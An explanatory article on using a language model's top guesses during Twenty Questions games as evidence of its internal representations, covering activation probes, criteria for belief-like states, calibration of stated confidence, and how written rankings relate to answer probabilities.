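# Asking a language model for its top guesses during a dialogue as evidence of what it represents

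## The guessing game and three meanings of "represented"

In a top-guess probe, a researcher asks a language model for its most likely answers in the middle of a dialogue. Guessing games suit the probe because the researcher knows the right answer and the list can change with every turn. Zhang, Lu and Jaitly introduced the probe for language models in *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (2023). They took the changing lists as a sign that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, holds a taxonomy of things and people (a tree of categories in which each member inherits the properties of the categories above it). Whether the lists can support that conclusion depends on how the game works, how a language model produces text, and what "represented" means.

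### The game

Twenty Questions has two players. The answerer picks or receives a hidden item, such as a guitar. The guesser asks yes-or-no questions and wins by naming the item within twenty turns. Some versions also allow "maybe", since a chopstick, for example, may or may not be metal.

The guesser's job is much harder than the answerer's. To answer "Is it made of metal?", the answerer needs only the item and the question, while the guesser needs all the earlier questions and answers. A guesser who names one item per turn can test only twenty items, but nineteen yes-or-no questions that each split the remaining candidates in half can separate 2^19 = 524,288 items, which leaves the last turn for the guess. To choose such questions, the guesser needs some idea of which candidates remain, because "Does it have strings?" is an excellent question for musical instruments but is wasted on kitchen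 tools.

A guesser has to keep track of what still fits, but can do this in different ways. One person might keep a short list of items in mind. Another might keep only a description ("some instrument, not a wind one") and think of particular items when asked. Both could play well and give five sensible guesses on request.

### From transcript to text

A language model receives the game as text. Software cuts the transcript into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes what happens next. The numbers pass through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms the numbers at each position. The numbers computed in these layers are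 the model's activations. The model uses the activations at the last position of the last layer to compute its token probabilities, one for each possible next token. Late in a game about instruments, after the words "Is it a", the token "guitar" might get a probability of 0.4, "ukulele" 0.2 and "refrigerator" almost nothing.

To produce text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the transcript and runs the model again. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favours more likely tokens. In effect, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At the temperature of 0.8 that Zhang and colleagues used for the guesser, a two-to-one advantage becomes about 2.4 to one. At 0.2, their setting for the answerer, it becomes 32 to one. A written guess is therefore only one draw, and a second run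 from the same transcript can give a different guess even though the token probabilities were the same.

The model keeps no private memory between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, calls the service stateless: the developer sends the full conversation each time, and the earlier replies in it need not have come from the model. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes its text requests the same way. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still works from the earlier text. Whatever tracks the candidates at turn 14 must be recomputed from that text or read from a cache of numbers already computed from it. A researcher can therefore create a side branch by copying the dialogue, putting the probe in the copy, and continuing the original game without it.

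The guesses are harder to interpret when a model writes out reasoning before it replies. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a developer can send the reasoning from earlier turns back to the model, and on recent models the usable parts stay in context. At turn 14, such a model may read its earlier reasoning along with the questions and answers, possibly including a list of candidates it wrote at turn 13. The researcher may not be able to check, because Anthropic returns this reasoning in encrypted form.

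### Two things called probing

Zhang and colleagues used "probing" to mean asking the model in words. In other research on neural networks, the word usually means training a classifier, called an activation probe, on a model's internal states. In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020), Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues froze a set of trained dialogue models, ran them on conversations, and trained a small classifier to predict properties such as the user's intent from the models' internal states. They contrasted this with earlier evaluations of open-ended dialogue systems, which had looked only at the text the systems produced. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the general form, in which the network turns an input x into activations f(x) at some layer and a classifier g learns to map f(x) to a property z.

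Asking in words needs nothing beyond the ability to send text, so it works on closed commercial models. What comes back is more behaviour, a reply to one particular request, and a model's account of itself can drift from what it does elsewhere. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options described by four attributes and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of the new ones. The attribute that the models named matched the main driver inferred from their choices only 61% of the time. (The inferred driver is itself a reconstruction, so some of the gap may lie there.)

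An activation probe can detect information that the model never writes. It requires labelled examples of the property and access to the activations, which outsiders generally have only for models with public weights. Token probabilities require an intermediate level of access, since the provider has to release them but the user doesn't need to see inside the network. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, developers quote an error message indicating that token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models.

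### "Guitar" at turn 14

In one of the published games, the hidden item is a guitar. By turn 14, GPT-4 had established, among other things, that the item was man-made, not electronic, and a stringed musical instrument. When asked in a side branch for its top five guesses, it listed ukulele, violin, guitar, mandolin and harp. In the game itself, it then asked whether the item was common in a symphony orchestra. Saying that the model represents "guitar" at this turn could mean any of three things. Outsiders can't access GPT-4's activations, so the tests below are for a model with public weights.

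The weakest claim is that "guitar" is recoverable from the activations. The classifier's target cannot simply be the hidden item, since the answers so far fit several instruments equally well. A better target is whether guitar still fits the answers. The researcher collects many games, labels each turn, trains the classifier on some games and tests it on others. A standard measure of success is mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about the property z once the activations R are known:

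I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here H is entropy, the average surprise of learning a value. If guitar still fits in half of the test cases, H(z) is 1 bit. A classifier that is right 90% of the time, both when guitar fits and when it doesn't, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it has recovered about 0.53 bits.

A good score may still show little about the model. The transcript contains a question about strings and a "yes", and a classifier given only those words might do just as well. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore counts an internal model of the world as learned only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. Across Saleh and colleagues' eight tasks, a baseline that averaged ready-made word vectors reached 74.5% accuracy, nearly matching the classifiers on their larger dialogue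 models, which averaged at most 75.9%.

Recoverable information can also be a tiny part of what a network's activations contain. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a classifier could detect speech sounds in the top layers of a network tuned to identify speakers, although those sounds explained a negligible share of the variation in the activations.

The claim that the model *uses* "guitar" is stronger. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the difference with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets, and someone who only mops up milk with it uses neither. For Yetman, an internal state represents something only if the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to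 the thing represented, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction between information that is present and information that enters the computation, and cite earlier work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

The usual test is to intervene. The researcher alters the activations so that the classifier now reads "guitar no longer fits", and watches what the model does next. The orchestra question separates violin and harp from ukulele, guitar and mandolin. Without guitar it still splits the other four evenly, so an unchanged question would not show that the "guitar" state had no effect. The next turn is a better test, because there GPT-4 asked whether the item was a guitar. If the altered state matters in the expected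 way, the probability of "guitar" in that guess should fall while "ukulele" and "mandolin" stay equally likely relative to each other as before. If the model's output is disrupted much more broadly, the intervention may only have damaged the network. Even a clear effect shows only that a part matters under that disturbance, not what the part does. Hu and colleagues draw a warning from research on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

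Accounts of representation also differ on what a state must be used for. Yetman discusses a rival account by Harding, on which a state represents something relative to a particular task. Suppose "guitar" shapes the list that the model writes in the side branch but doesn't affect the questions it asks in the game. On Harding's account, the model could then count as representing "guitar" for the task of listing. Yetman wants a representation to help explain behaviour across the range of tasks where the thing is relevant, and on that view the case for representation would be much weaker. This disagreement matters for top-guess probes because writing a list and choosing a question are different tasks.

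The third claim is that the model organises "guitar" within a specified structure, for example as a stringed instrument, which is a kind of musical instrument, which is a kind of man-made object. Neither recovering "guitar" nor showing that the model uses it would establish this, because a model could produce the same guesses from a loose set of features (has strings, often wooden, portable) without a tree. A claim about structure has to predict how items are related. In a tree, changing the state for "stringed instrument" should affect guitar, violin and harp together.

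Evidence about structure can come from a network's answers as well as from its internals. Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a language model sixty colour codes with their names and tested it on colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they changed all the pairings but kept the relations between colours intact, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the pairings at random, it dropped to 13%. The model apparently drew on how the colours relate to one another. The comparison with the shuffled pairings supports this conclusion, but a list of five guesses on its own provides no such comparison.

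### When a state counts as a belief

One might go further and say that at turn 14 the model *believes* the item is probably a ukulele. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state belief-like. They doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, so they apply the conditions to an internal state together with a method for reading it, such as an activation probe.

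Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right when the model ought to know the answer. In the game, most of the items that the state marks as still possible should fit the replies. Accuracy is not enough, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test data. In earlier work, the same two philosophers examined activation probes that seemed to detect true statements. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included sentences with "not".

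Coherence requires the readings to follow the rules of logic and probability and to stay consistent when statements are reworded. If the state gives "it is a guitar" a probability of 0.3, it should give "it is not a guitar" about 0.7. Coherence is also weak on its own, because readings that track "most Westerners believe it" can be nearly as coherent as readings that track "it is true".

Uniformity requires one method of reading to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on games about instruments would also work on games about food. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this condition as useful to people interpreting models, but concede some weak evidence against it in existing models. Use, introduced above, requires the state to help determine what the model writes, in the way a belief would. They regard it as hard to test, because the same belief can lead to quite different outputs depending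 on what else the model is doing. A guesser that favours "ukulele" might name it at once or might first ask a question to rule it out.

None of the four covers how beliefs should change over time. The standard Bayesian rule is that after learning E, a believer's new probabilities should equal the old ones conditional on E, or P₁(·) = P₀(· | E). Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect some such consistency within a single dialogue, but they leave the question open. It is hard to leave open in a guessing game, because every reply from the answerer is a new E.

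## How the top-guess probe works

Zhang and colleagues ran the probe before every question to see how the guesses change with each reply. This included the first question, when GPT-4 had no information about the hidden item. In one game, its first guesses were computer, cellphone, book, car and house, which look like its defaults for something a person might have in mind.

### One turn of the procedure

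Suppose the guesser has asked ten questions and received ten replies. Before question 11, the researcher does the following:

1. Copy the transcript into a side branch.
2. Add the probe text at the end and run the guesser on the result.
3. Record the five guesses in the order in which the model wrote them.
4. Discard the branch, including the list.
5. Return to the original transcript and let the guesser ask question 11.

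After the answerer replies, the researcher starts again with the longer transcript.

Discarding the branch keeps the probe from affecting the game and makes the lists more informative. The guesser's context never includes its earlier lists, so it can't copy names from them. Any resemblance between the lists at turns 11 and 12 must come from the text that both transcripts share or from the model's general habits.

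The probe text in the 2023 study follows the dialogue history and is the beginning of a statement that the model finishes. It starts with "Based on the information provided", includes the phrase "the top 5 most likely concrete entities" and ends with "I think you are thinking of" and a colon. "I" is the guesser and "you" is the answerer, so the model keeps its role in the game. The model also has to supply five names, however many plausible candidates it has.

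The word "concrete" may mean "specific", which would rule out a guess like "a musical instrument", or "physical", which would steer the model away from some of the study's hidden items, such as professions, sports and events. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the word or report results with other wordings. Each list is a single random draw, like the questions in the game.

### The 2023 study and newer scores

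Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how well language models ask questions, and the probe was a small part of their work. They compiled lists of 500 common things, from foods and furniture to mythical creatures, and 500 celebrities. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, answered the questions. Zhang and colleagues did not show it the earlier dialogue, because doing so had made its replies less accurate. About a fifth of its replies about things were "maybe". The guesser won if it wrote the item's exact name within 20 turns, so "couch" would not count if the item was "sofa".

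Volunteers checked 300 of the answerer's replies for each collection and found errors in about 3%. If the errors are independent, about 43% of 18-turn games contain at least one. A listed guess can therefore be wrong and still fit every reply the guesser received.

GPT-4 won 31% of its games on things and 50% on celebrities, and its games lasted between 17 and 18 turns on average. GPT-3.5 won 28% and 27%. Vicuna 7B, a small model with public weights, won 9% and 6%. On the 30 things that human volunteers also played, GPT-4 won 49%, so the choice of items apparently matters a lot. The humans won 24% on the same things. Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 outperformed people by a large margin, but their volunteers were unpaid and may not all have tried very hard. (One of them opened a game with "What is the meaning of life?")

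These scores are now out of date. Later games give some idea of how newer models play, though their items and rules are too different for a direct comparison. In *GuessingGame* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B won 39.4% of games in which it could ask any kind of question, not only yes-or-no ones. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) reports 35.8% for GPT-5-mini in a 20-turn game about what objects can be used for. That figure excludes the many games that an automatic rule checker stopped, and it is still below the human score.

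In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash at Twenty Questions. Uncertainty about the hidden item usually fell quickly at first, then often levelled off once only similar candidates remained. When they gave several models the same finished dialogue and asked each for the answer, the stronger models named it more reliably. A model may therefore guess poorly because it failed to put the evidence together, even if it had all the evidence it needed.

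The most recent models appear in a stricter game. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, showed the guesser N Wikipedia paragraphs and let it ask exactly log₂ N questions before naming the one that the answerer held. The same model played both roles. Five of the six models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, won between 45 and 56 of 68 games. Their pooled results fit a simple formula in which each round succeeds with probability p = 0.928 and a win requires every round to succeed:

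P(win) = p^(log₂ N)

For 1,024 paragraphs and ten questions, this gives about 47%. Claude Opus 5 won only 28 games, but 82% of its losses came from wrong replies it gave as the answerer. So a low score in a guessing game can be weak evidence about the guesser.

### The "guitar" game, turn by turn

The game about a guitar is the main published example of the probe. The table shows nine of the game's fifteen turns, with the questions shortened.

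| Turn | Guesses before the question, in order | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | book, computer, car, building, smartphone | Man-made? | Yes |
| 3 | computer, car, building, book, smartphone | Fits in one hand? | Yes |
| 4 | smartphone, book, pen, key, mug | Electronic? | No |
| 5 | book, pen, key, mug, deck of cards | For writing or drawing? | No |
| 11 | deck of cards, book, paintbrush, puzzle, dice | Linked to music? | Yes |
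| 12 | harmonica, guitar pick, ocarina, castanets, recorder | An instrument? | Yes |
| 13 | harmonica, recorder, kazoo, maracas, tambourine | Stringed? | Yes |
| 14 | ukulele, violin, guitar, mandolin, harp | Common in an orchestra? | No |
| 15 | guitar, ukulele, banjo, mandolin, lute | A guitar? | Correct |

Zhang and colleagues saw a strategy of dividing up the most likely candidates, especially in the first ten turns. The question at turn 3 separates the computer, the car and the building from the book and the smartphone, and the "yes" removes the large objects from the list. The "no" at turn 4 removes the smartphone, so the other four guesses move up one place and a deck of cards is added at the end. GPT-4 kept those four in the same order even though it could not see its turn-4 list when it wrote the one for turn 5, which is encouraging for a method that samples only one list per turn.

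At turn 11, by contrast, none of the five guesses had much to do with music, so the "yes" replaced the whole list. Zhang and colleagues call this backtracking and suggest that the top guesses had become too similar and the model realised it had overlooked other classes of things. The list can't show such a realisation, though, because a habit of going through the common kinds of leisure would also lead to the question about music. GPT-4 had learned at turn 8 that the item was for entertainment or leisure, and it then asked about sports, board games and music in turn.

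Some of the changes have no obvious cause in the replies. The lists at turns 2 and 3 contain the same five man-made objects. Learning that the item is man-made gives no reason to reorder them, but the book fell from first place to fourth. At turn 15 the guitar overtook the ukulele, although the reply about orchestras hardly favours it. Random sampling could explain both changes. Repeating the probe several times at the same turn would show whether it does, but the published tables give only one list per turn.

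A second game, about the basketball player LeBron James, raises the same doubt. Its table shows four guesses per turn. James enters the list in third place at turn 5, after an answer establishes that the celebrity is involved in sports, and he leads it from turn 8 until GPT-4 names him at turn 11. But at turn 7 the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo is in first place. The answer that follows is that the celebrity doesn't play American football, which is no evidence against Ronaldo, yet he is missing from the next list.

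The only other game with published lists shows three guesses per turn, and GPT-4 lost it (the hidden item was a yoga mat). Together the three games contain 46 lists, all from one model. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the hidden item appeared in the lists, how high it ranked or how much the lists varied between runs, so the evidence from the original probe is limited to a handful of examples. They also became more careful in their wording, calling it "evident" in the 2023 preprint that the model seeks to divide the most likely candidates, but writing in the version for a 2024 conference that "it seems" to do so.

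### Asking the model how sure it is

Zhang and colleagues also asked the guesser to rate its confidence in its top guesses from 1 to 5, to see whether uncertainty could explain turns like the eleventh, where the model switched to a new category. GPT-4's stated uncertainty coincided with large changes in its lists. The researchers found that weaker models such as Vicuna gave guesses or ratings that made little sense.

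They give no ratings, no correlation coefficient and no definition of a large shift. One could measure a shift by counting the names that change from one list to the next. In the guitar game, this number is zero between turns 2 and 3, one between turns 4 and 5, and five between turns 11 and 12. If the reported pattern holds in this game, GPT-4 should have rated its confidence lower at turn 11 than at turns 2 and 4.

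Even a strong correlation would only connect two kinds of written reply from the same model. It would suggest that the lists and the ratings depend on something in common, or that the model rates its confidence by how well the names on its list fit the dialogue. Finding out whether high ratings go with correct guesses requires checking the guesses against the hidden items. The result for Vicuna is also hard to interpret, since a small model may write a senseless list because it has lost track of the game or because it can't follow the request for a list.

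### Two later designs

Two studies from 2025 also asked for guesses at every turn and, unlike the 2023 study, scored them. Neither repeated the original five-name probe on a newer model.

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) hid an animal, fruit, landmark, sport or kind of weather, with 20 items per topic. After each reply, the guesser had to give its single best guess outside the dialogue. A second model checked the guess, and a correct guess won the game. GPT-4o-mini won 93% of the fruit games when it knew the topic and 20% when it didn't. For animals, it won 93% when it knew the topic and 97% when it didn't, perhaps because most models opened by asking whether the item was living.

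This design gives every turn a clear result, but it also changes the game. In the 2023 version, a wrong guess uses up a turn, whereas here the guesser gets up to 20 guesses on top of its 20 questions. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one would succeed in 64% of games. Real guesses aren't independent, since a model may repeat the same guess, but some wins will still be lucky guesses made while many candidates remained. Ending the game at the first correct guess also hides whether the model would have dropped the right answer a turn later, as GPT-4 dropped Ronaldo.

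Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) scored whole lists of guesses in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. The hidden item was one of 15 animals, and each game had ten questions. After each reply, they had the guesser name ten animals and then, in a separate request, rank them from most to least likely. A list scored ten points if the hidden animal came first, nine if it came second, and so on down to one point for tenth place. It scored zero if the animal was missing. They played five games per animal and repeated the listing 25 times at each turn, so each average covers 1,875 lists.

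The averages show steady progress, which the 2023 examples could only suggest. When GPT-4o-mini asked whatever question it thought best, the hidden animal's score rose from 0.1 after the first reply to 5.5 after the tenth. In another condition, the model wrote five possible questions and a program picked the one with the highest expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a question should bring. The program estimated this from 20 animals that still seemed possible. With these questions, the score reached 6.8. Because the probe measured both conditions in the same way, the scores show that the program's choices left the model better informed.

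The average score combines how often an animal appears in the lists with how high it ranks when it does. A score of 5.5 could mean that the animal always came fifth or sixth, or that it came first in 55% of the lists and was missing from the rest. Reporting the frequency and the rank separately would distinguish these cases.

### What the number of guesses, the wording and the branch change

The number of guesses requested, k, limits how many of the model's candidates a researcher can see. In the guitar game, "guitar" was missing from the first thirteen lists. GPT-4 may not have ruled it out, because a list of five omits any candidate ranked sixth or lower. With k = 1, "guitar" would have been missing at turn 14 too, because "ukulele" came first.

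Asking for only one guess can make a model seem to have no idea of a word that further guesses might include. In the word game Taboo, players guess a word from a description that avoids it and other forbidden words. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested the small model Gemma 3 4B on human descriptions of ten words. The model was right 0% of the time with one guess and 30% of the time when any of ten guesses counted. The ten guesses were sampled separately rather than listed in one answer.

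A large k, by contrast, can force the model to list candidates it has already ruled out. Before the last question in Potash's game, a perfect guesser should have two paragraphs left, so a request for five would make it add at least three that it had excluded. The lower guesses may then be filler, and a guess that contradicts earlier replies may show only that the model ran out of candidates. A researcher could avoid this by asking for up to five guesses, though the model would then also decide where to stop.

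The wording of the request also affects the list. Kobalczyk and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for either a list of animals or a diverse and representative set of them, then measured how evenly 330 typical questions split the resulting lists. Asking for diversity raised the score from 0.46 to 0.57 for lists of ten, but made little difference for lists of thirty (0.58 against 0.60). Diversity was useful to them because they used the lists to choose questions, but asking for it would be a poor way to find out which answers a model ranks as most likely. At turn 14 of the guitar game, for example, a model asked for diverse guesses might have left out the mandolin because it is too similar to the ukulele.

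Finally, the branch determines what the model reads before it guesses. Zhang and colleagues used the dialogue as it stood. Kobalczyk and colleagues had the model turn each question and reply into a statement about the animal, then included the list of statements in later requests. The model then doesn't have to follow a dialogue, so a good list of guesses may not show that it could have kept track of the original conversation.

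If a researcher left the lists in the game, the guesser could use them as notes. It might then play better or stick to an early mistake, and similar lists at successive turns would be unsurprising. Potash avoided this by giving his guessers all the paragraphs and the earlier questions and replies in each round, but no running list of what remained.

Even in a clean side branch, the list of guesses is harder to interpret if the model reasons before replying. The request may prompt a search through candidates that the model would not have done before its next question. The list would then show what the model can work out from the transcript, which may be more than it had worked out for the game. This effect could also vary from turn to turn. Potash found that the models' reasoning grew longer as the set of remaining candidates shrank, so a list late in the game may involve much more computation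 than an early one. Turning reasoning off in the branch would remove this difference, but the researcher would then be probing the model in a different mode from the one it plays in.

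## How a written ranking relates to the model's answer probabilities

The order of a model's written list doesn't have to match its probabilities for the answers. At turn 14 of the guitar game, GPT-4 listed the ukulele first and the guitar third, but it may not have given the ukulele the highest probability or the guitar the third highest. A researcher can measure a model's probability for an answer in several ways, and the results can disagree with each other as well as with the list.

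### Four quantities

The table shows four things a researcher could record at turn 14. The list is GPT-4's real one, and the other results are invented.

| Quantity | How to get it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Listed ranking | Ask once for five guesses | ukulele, violin, guitar, mandolin, harp |
| Stated probabilities | Ask for guesses with a percentage for each | ukulele 35%, guitar 30%, violin 15% |
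| Answer distribution | Ask for one guess in each of 100 separate side branches | ukulele 93 times, guitar 7 times |
| Token probabilities of a named answer | Read the model's probabilities for the tokens of "guitar" where the guess begins | 0.05 |

The last two are closely related, but they can differ because the model can word the same guess as "guitar", "a guitar" or "It's a guitar". Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, define the probability of an answer x as the total probability of all the replies that state it:

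π(x) = Σ P(y), summed over all replies y with φ(y) = x

Here φ is the rule that picks the answer out of a reply. Token probabilities give the probability of only one wording of an answer. If the tokenizer splits "ukulele" into "uk" and "ulele", its probability is P("uk") × P("ulele" | "uk"). If the model reasons before it guesses, the token probabilities also depend on the reasoning it wrote, whereas the answer distribution averages over all the reasoning it could have written.

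A practical drawback of the answer distribution is that the researcher has to estimate it from a limited number of replies. An answer with a probability of 0.1 will be missing from a sample of ten replies about 35% of the time. For the difference between an answer at 0.4 and one at 0.3 to be twice its standard error, the researcher needs about 280 replies. Token probabilities, where available, don't have this problem.

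### Why the second name need not be the second likeliest

Each name in a list becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so the probability of a list of k guesses is a product:

P(g₁, …, gₖ | h) = ∏ P(gᵢ | h, g₁, …, gᵢ₋₁)

Here h is the dialogue together with the request for a list. Only the first factor resembles the answer distribution, and even that is conditioned on a request for several guesses instead of one. The second factor is the probability of a name given that the model has just written another, which can be very different from the name's probability as a single guess.

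Suppose that a model has four candidates, with the invented probabilities below.

| Candidate | As a single answer | After "guitar", if the model only removes it | After "guitar", in this model's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| guitar | 0.40 | – | – |
| drum | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| violin | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ukulele | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

In this model, writing "guitar" makes "ukulele" much more likely to come next, perhaps because the two words often appear together in text. The list is now most likely to begin guitar, ukulele (0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20), even though ukulele was initially the least likely of the four candidates. Guitar, drum has a probability of only 0.08. If writing "guitar" had only removed guitar from the options, the other three would have kept their relative probabilities, and drum would have been the most likely to come second.

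The order can be wrong even without such associations. If the model draws each name at random from those that remain, in proportion to the single-answer probabilities, it will write all four names in the right order in about 13% of lists (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.67). At the temperature of 0.8 that the 2023 study used, the figure rises to about 17%.

Repeating the probe would help tell these cases apart. Among lists that begin with the guitar, the drum should come second about half the time if the model draws at random, and nearly always if it ranks its candidates. If the ukulele keeps coming second, the first name is probably influencing the next. Kobalczyk and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for the ranking separately, so that the model had all ten animals in its context before it chose which to put first.

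In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) looked inside two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, as they listed three facts, such as three cities in one country. At every step, the small neural networks within the middle and later layers raised the scores of all three answers, including any the model had already written. Later layers then lowered the scores of the answers already on the list. This is somewhat encouraging for the top-guess probe, because the third answer already had support before the model wrote the first.

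But the models also used the earlier answers to recall the next one. Yan and Jia disturbed the activations for the earlier answers and then restored parts of the network one at a time. Restoring the most important parts changed the probability of the next answer by about 0.55 or more, so the dependence in the formula can be large. However, they analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct, and in a guessing game at most one name can be correct.

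### Asking a model and measuring it

A researcher who has access to token probabilities may not need a written list. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities with asking the model about them, using simpler tasks. To find out which verb a model expects after "The keys to the cabinet", one can read the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after those words, or quote the words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

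Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series on predicting words, judging whether a sentence was plausible and judging grammar. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than prompting the models for answers. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the prompt's wording moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about language doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. The models are now very old, and they tried only three kinds of prompt, without worked examples, so the size of the gap may differ today.

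Asking a model for five ranked guesses is very different from plain word prediction. The 2023 probe is slightly closer to word prediction because the model completes a sentence instead of answering a question about itself.

In a guessing game, though, the right direct measurement is less obvious. Hu and Levy could compare a model's answers with the probabilities it assigned to the next word of a sentence. At turn 14, GPT-4's next move in the game was a question about orchestras, not a guess. A researcher could read the probability of "guitar" after the words "Is it a", but the result would partly depend on how likely the model was to guess now rather than ask a broader question first. Ending the side branch with "My guess is a" removes that choice, but it sets the model a different task from the one in the game, as asking for the list also does.

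### Guesses with percentages

A ranked list shows the order of the guesses but not how far apart their probabilities are. To estimate the gaps, one can ask for a percentage next to each guess, as Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did with five models, including GPT-4, in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested whether the percentages were well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. For comparison, they also sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common one as the model's confidence.

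Stated percentages were usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. On a set of science questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.219 with sampling, 0.201 when it gave one guess with a percentage, and 0.056 when it gave four. Considering alternatives apparently made the model less overconfident about its top guess. The benefit was less consistent for Claude 1 and Llama 2.

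A model's stated percentages can be well calibrated and still differ from its own answer distribution. Suppose a model answers "guitar" in 95 of 100 side branches but is right in only 60% of such games. A stated probability of 60% would be perfectly calibrated but far from the 95% rate at which the model gives that answer. Tian and colleagues also scored only the guess with the highest percentage. They didn't check whether the lower guesses were right as often as their percentages implied, and those guesses are the main reason for asking for a list.

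The percentages a model gives to competing answers may be inconsistent. In an example from *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025), two competing answers add up to 110%. Wang, Ma and Liu instead had models list all the possible answers with percentages that sum to 100, and added the option "None of the above" for open-ended questions. On these questions, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.186 when it gave two guesses, 0.100 when it gave the full distribution, and 0.126 when it gave the full distribution without "None of the above".

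A "none of these" option would be useful in a top-guess probe. Before the first question of Twenty Questions, the hidden item could be almost anything, so a sensible player might give that option 95%. A list of five names alone looks the same whether their combined probability is 5% or 100%.

Asking for alternatives can also change the first answer. On olympiad mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, got 73.4% right when it gave one answer with a confidence and 68.4% when it gave two guesses. On open-ended questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 67.2% to 64.8%. A guessing game is more like the second case because several answers are plausible at once. Still, a researcher can't assume that the first name on a list is the one the model would have given if asked for only one.

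Asking for percentages also doesn't seem to produce more alternatives than asking for a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports the share of valid answers to simple questions that models included in lists of up to 100 answers. GPT-4o included 93% without percentages and 87% with them, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model included 92% without and 94% with.

The choice of measure also affects how a model seems to respond to evidence, such as a reply in a guessing game. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) measured the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with stated percentages, token probabilities and repeated sampling. Good evidence for the right answer raised all three. When the evidence gave the right answer only by luck, for example through a guess or a vague memory, token probabilities and sampling showed slightly higher confidence, but the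 stated percentages did not change significantly. A researcher who probes a model before and after a reply could therefore find a change in confidence with one method and none with another.

### Can a model summarise its own answers?

Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, tested directly whether a model can describe its own answer distribution. Their metric compares a summary, such as "probably Lyon, but possibly Marseille", with the answers the model gives when asked the same question many times. A judge model predicts missing words in further answers to the question, once after reading the summary and once after reading a sample of the answers. The score is the distance between the two sets of predictions, so a low score means that the summary was about as informative as the sample. A summary does worse if it omits an answer the model often gives or adds one it never gives,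 whether or not those answers are true.

The metric scored good summaries above ones with altered facts in 98.8% of pairs, and above accurate ones that left out some possibilities or details in 93.2%. It agreed with the majority view of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The main experiment tested 16 models from the Qwen2.5, Phi, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families on 3,000 factual questions. The baseline was a single "greedy" answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next token. Kirchhof and colleagues compared it with two summaries of the possible answers, one written in a single pass and one written after step-by-step reasoning. They also drew 10 or 20 independent answers from the model and asked it to summarise them. The table gives the scores for six of the models, multiplied by 1,000. Lower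 scores are better.

| Model | Greedy answer | One-pass summary | Step-by-step summary | Summary of 10 answers | Summary of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Ministral 8B | 107 | 106 | 105 | 101 | 100 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |

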